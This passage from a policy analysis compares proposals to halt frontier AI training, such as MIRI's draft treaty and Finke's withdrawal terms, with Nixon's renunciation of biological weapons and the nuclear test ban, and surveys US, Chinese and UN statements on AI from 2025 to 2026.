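Premise 2 is thus mostly true under the MIRI draft, but only because it assumes that existing models are not dangerous enough to need controls on their use. Barnett explains that if someone trained a model that was dangerous enough, inspectors would have to monitor what chips were running, perhaps even in small clusters, or allow only approved models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors also could not confirm that a state had deleted every copy, since the weights of a leading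 open model fit in about a terabyte. A stop that came too late could therefore put much tighter limits on military use than one that came sooner.

Finke's proposal gives more attention to how an agreement would end. It recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke chose that notice period partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory could respond if a country outside the agreement began building one.

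MIRI's draft also lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", but requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the state would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would lose most of its hedge just when it felt unsafe enough to leave. Defence officials would probably resist this clause more than the limits on fine-tuning.

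### Giving up biological weapons

Governments have sometimes given up weapons when they thought their other weapons were enough. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American biological research to defence, such as immunisation. He did not make this conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same.

The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) begins by abolishing the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare". Officials would now treat the two programmes separately. The chemical programme continued, to deter other countries from using chemical weapons, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*. The United States also had a very large nuclear arsenal. Separating the programmes allowed Nixon to give up the biological programme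 without weakening the chemical one.

The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) reports that the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that biological weapons were unnecessary. The foundation exists to promote Nixon's legacy, so its account may be oversimplified. A case study described in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes Nixon's decision to end the program to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

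The most important assurance was probably that the United States could deter an attack without these weapons. Officials were confident enough of this to act before there was a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its own programme. If a government is sure enough of premise 1, it may not insist on premise 4.

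Frontier AI is harder to give up, because defence officials say they want it. Nixon's example would be most useful to a government that could separate frontier training from military AI in general, and tell its armed forces that they were losing only frontier training.

### The nuclear test ban

The test ban is a closer precedent, because it would have let the United States keep its existing weapons but restricted how it developed new ones. On 11 August 1995, President Bill Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning every nuclear test explosion, however small. In *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) said the energy secretary and the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories had assured him they could maintain the arsenal without tests through "stockpile stewardship", a programme of experiments and other scientific work to keep the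 existing warheads safe and reliable.

The Independent reported at the time that Clinton had rejected a Pentagon request for explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT to check the safety of the stockpile. He offered other safeguards instead. International Information Programs' *Fact Sheet*, a State Department document, lists them. The table compares these safeguards with possible equivalents for frontier training and with MIRI's draft.

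| Test-ban safeguard | Possible equivalent for AI | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A stewardship programme to keep warheads safe and reliable | Regular tests of stored models on military tasks | Allows this but sets up no such programme |
| Modern laboratories that attract and keep nuclear scientists | Research centres that keep AI specialists | Restricts research that would make general models more capable |
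| The basic ability to resume tests if the treaty no longer applied | Chips and staff ready for a new training run | Lets states keep monitored chips, but not if they withdraw |
| Research into better monitoring | The same | Includes it |
| Broad intelligence gathering on other states' programmes | The same | Requires the United States and China each to check compliance independently |
| Withdrawal if officials could no longer vouch for a critical weapon | Withdrawal if stored models failed at a critical task | Allows withdrawal, with 12 months' notice and the loss of larger chip clusters |

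Clinton also introduced an annual review in which officials would certify the stockpile. He admitted he could not rule out the stewardship programme falling short, "however unlikely" that was. If the defence and energy secretaries told him they could no longer certify a critical weapon, he was prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test.

These assurances persuaded some senior officers. In remarks reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Clinton later said that four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, including Colin Powell, agreed with the serving chairman that the treaty was in America's interest.

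They did not win over enough senators. *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, published in 1995 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed out that the Senate had just voted 56 to 44 to fund the kind of tests that Clinton wanted to ban. Approving a treaty would take 67 votes if all 100 senators voted. Heritage also argued that other countries could cheat with very small explosions that nobody could verify. Clinton had admitted that American monitoring could not detect such tests with high confidence, and had promised research to improve it.

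On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that the stockpile stewardship program would keep the arsenal reliable and that monitoring would detect every small test. Party politics and a hurried debate also influenced the vote, so it reflected more than senators' views of the safeguards.

A promise from the people responsible for the weapons, backed by money and an option to withdraw, seems to have persuaded officials most. The Senate was less persuaded by Clinton's promises, which relied on stewardship that would take years to prove and better monitoring that did not yet exist. Supporters of a halt to frontier training would therefore have a stronger case if cyber and intelligence agencies had already tested stored models on classified tasks and their heads were willing to vouch for them.

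AI makes this easier in one respect, because warheads contain materials that age, while an intact copy of a model's weights will perform the same calculations in ten years. But a model's certificate would still need regular renewal, because enemies could change their software and learn the model's weaknesses. Undetected cheating could also matter more with AI. A country that already had the bomb might learn fairly little from a very small nuclear test, but one secret training run could produce a much better cyber weapon.

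The test ban also offers some evidence against Salib's view of China. China signed the treaty in 1996 after 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. It accepted permanently having less test experience, perhaps because a smaller arsenal was enough to deter an attack. But its commitment was limited, since it never ratified the treaty, and it would be less likely to feel secure in second place in cyber operations.

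China finished a last series of nuclear tests before it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and France endorsed a complete ban only on the understanding that it would first carry out its planned tests in the Pacific. An AI agreement with a known starting date could likewise cause a rush of frontier training just before that date.

### What governments say now

No major government has proposed stopping frontier training. An executive order Trump signed in January 2025 makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His AI Action Plan, published that July, encourages open-weight models because they could become world standards and because some businesses and governments cannot send sensitive data to the makers of closed models. The administration therefore accepts much of the case for using open models but wants the United States to keep making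 the best ones. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump brought together leading technology executives in September 2026 to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

China's official statements put more emphasis on cooperation. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, supports open-source development and international work on AI safety, but does not call for a halt. A 2021 position paper urges major countries to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI. A restraint agreement would be consistent with that principle, but the PLA's requests for AI in cyber attack and command systems show that China is still competing.

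The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss the dangers. Before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concerns about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the meeting's agenda. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that AI was among the subjects for Xi's visit to the White House that September.

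When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This went further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC after the talks that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026).

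This promise limits only how armies use AI, so an army could keep it and still train a stronger model every month. But it resembles the first stage of MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, in which the two countries would jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify.

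At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He has not asked for a halt to frontier training.

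The next day Guterres told the Security Council that humans must keep control over life-and-death decisions, and renewed his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. He also wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not propose a limit on training, but inspectors would need similar methods to enforce one, so this work could make such an agreement more practical.

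Smaller states may instead want such a framework to let them build their own AI. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. MIRI's limit would rule out some of the national models described earlier.
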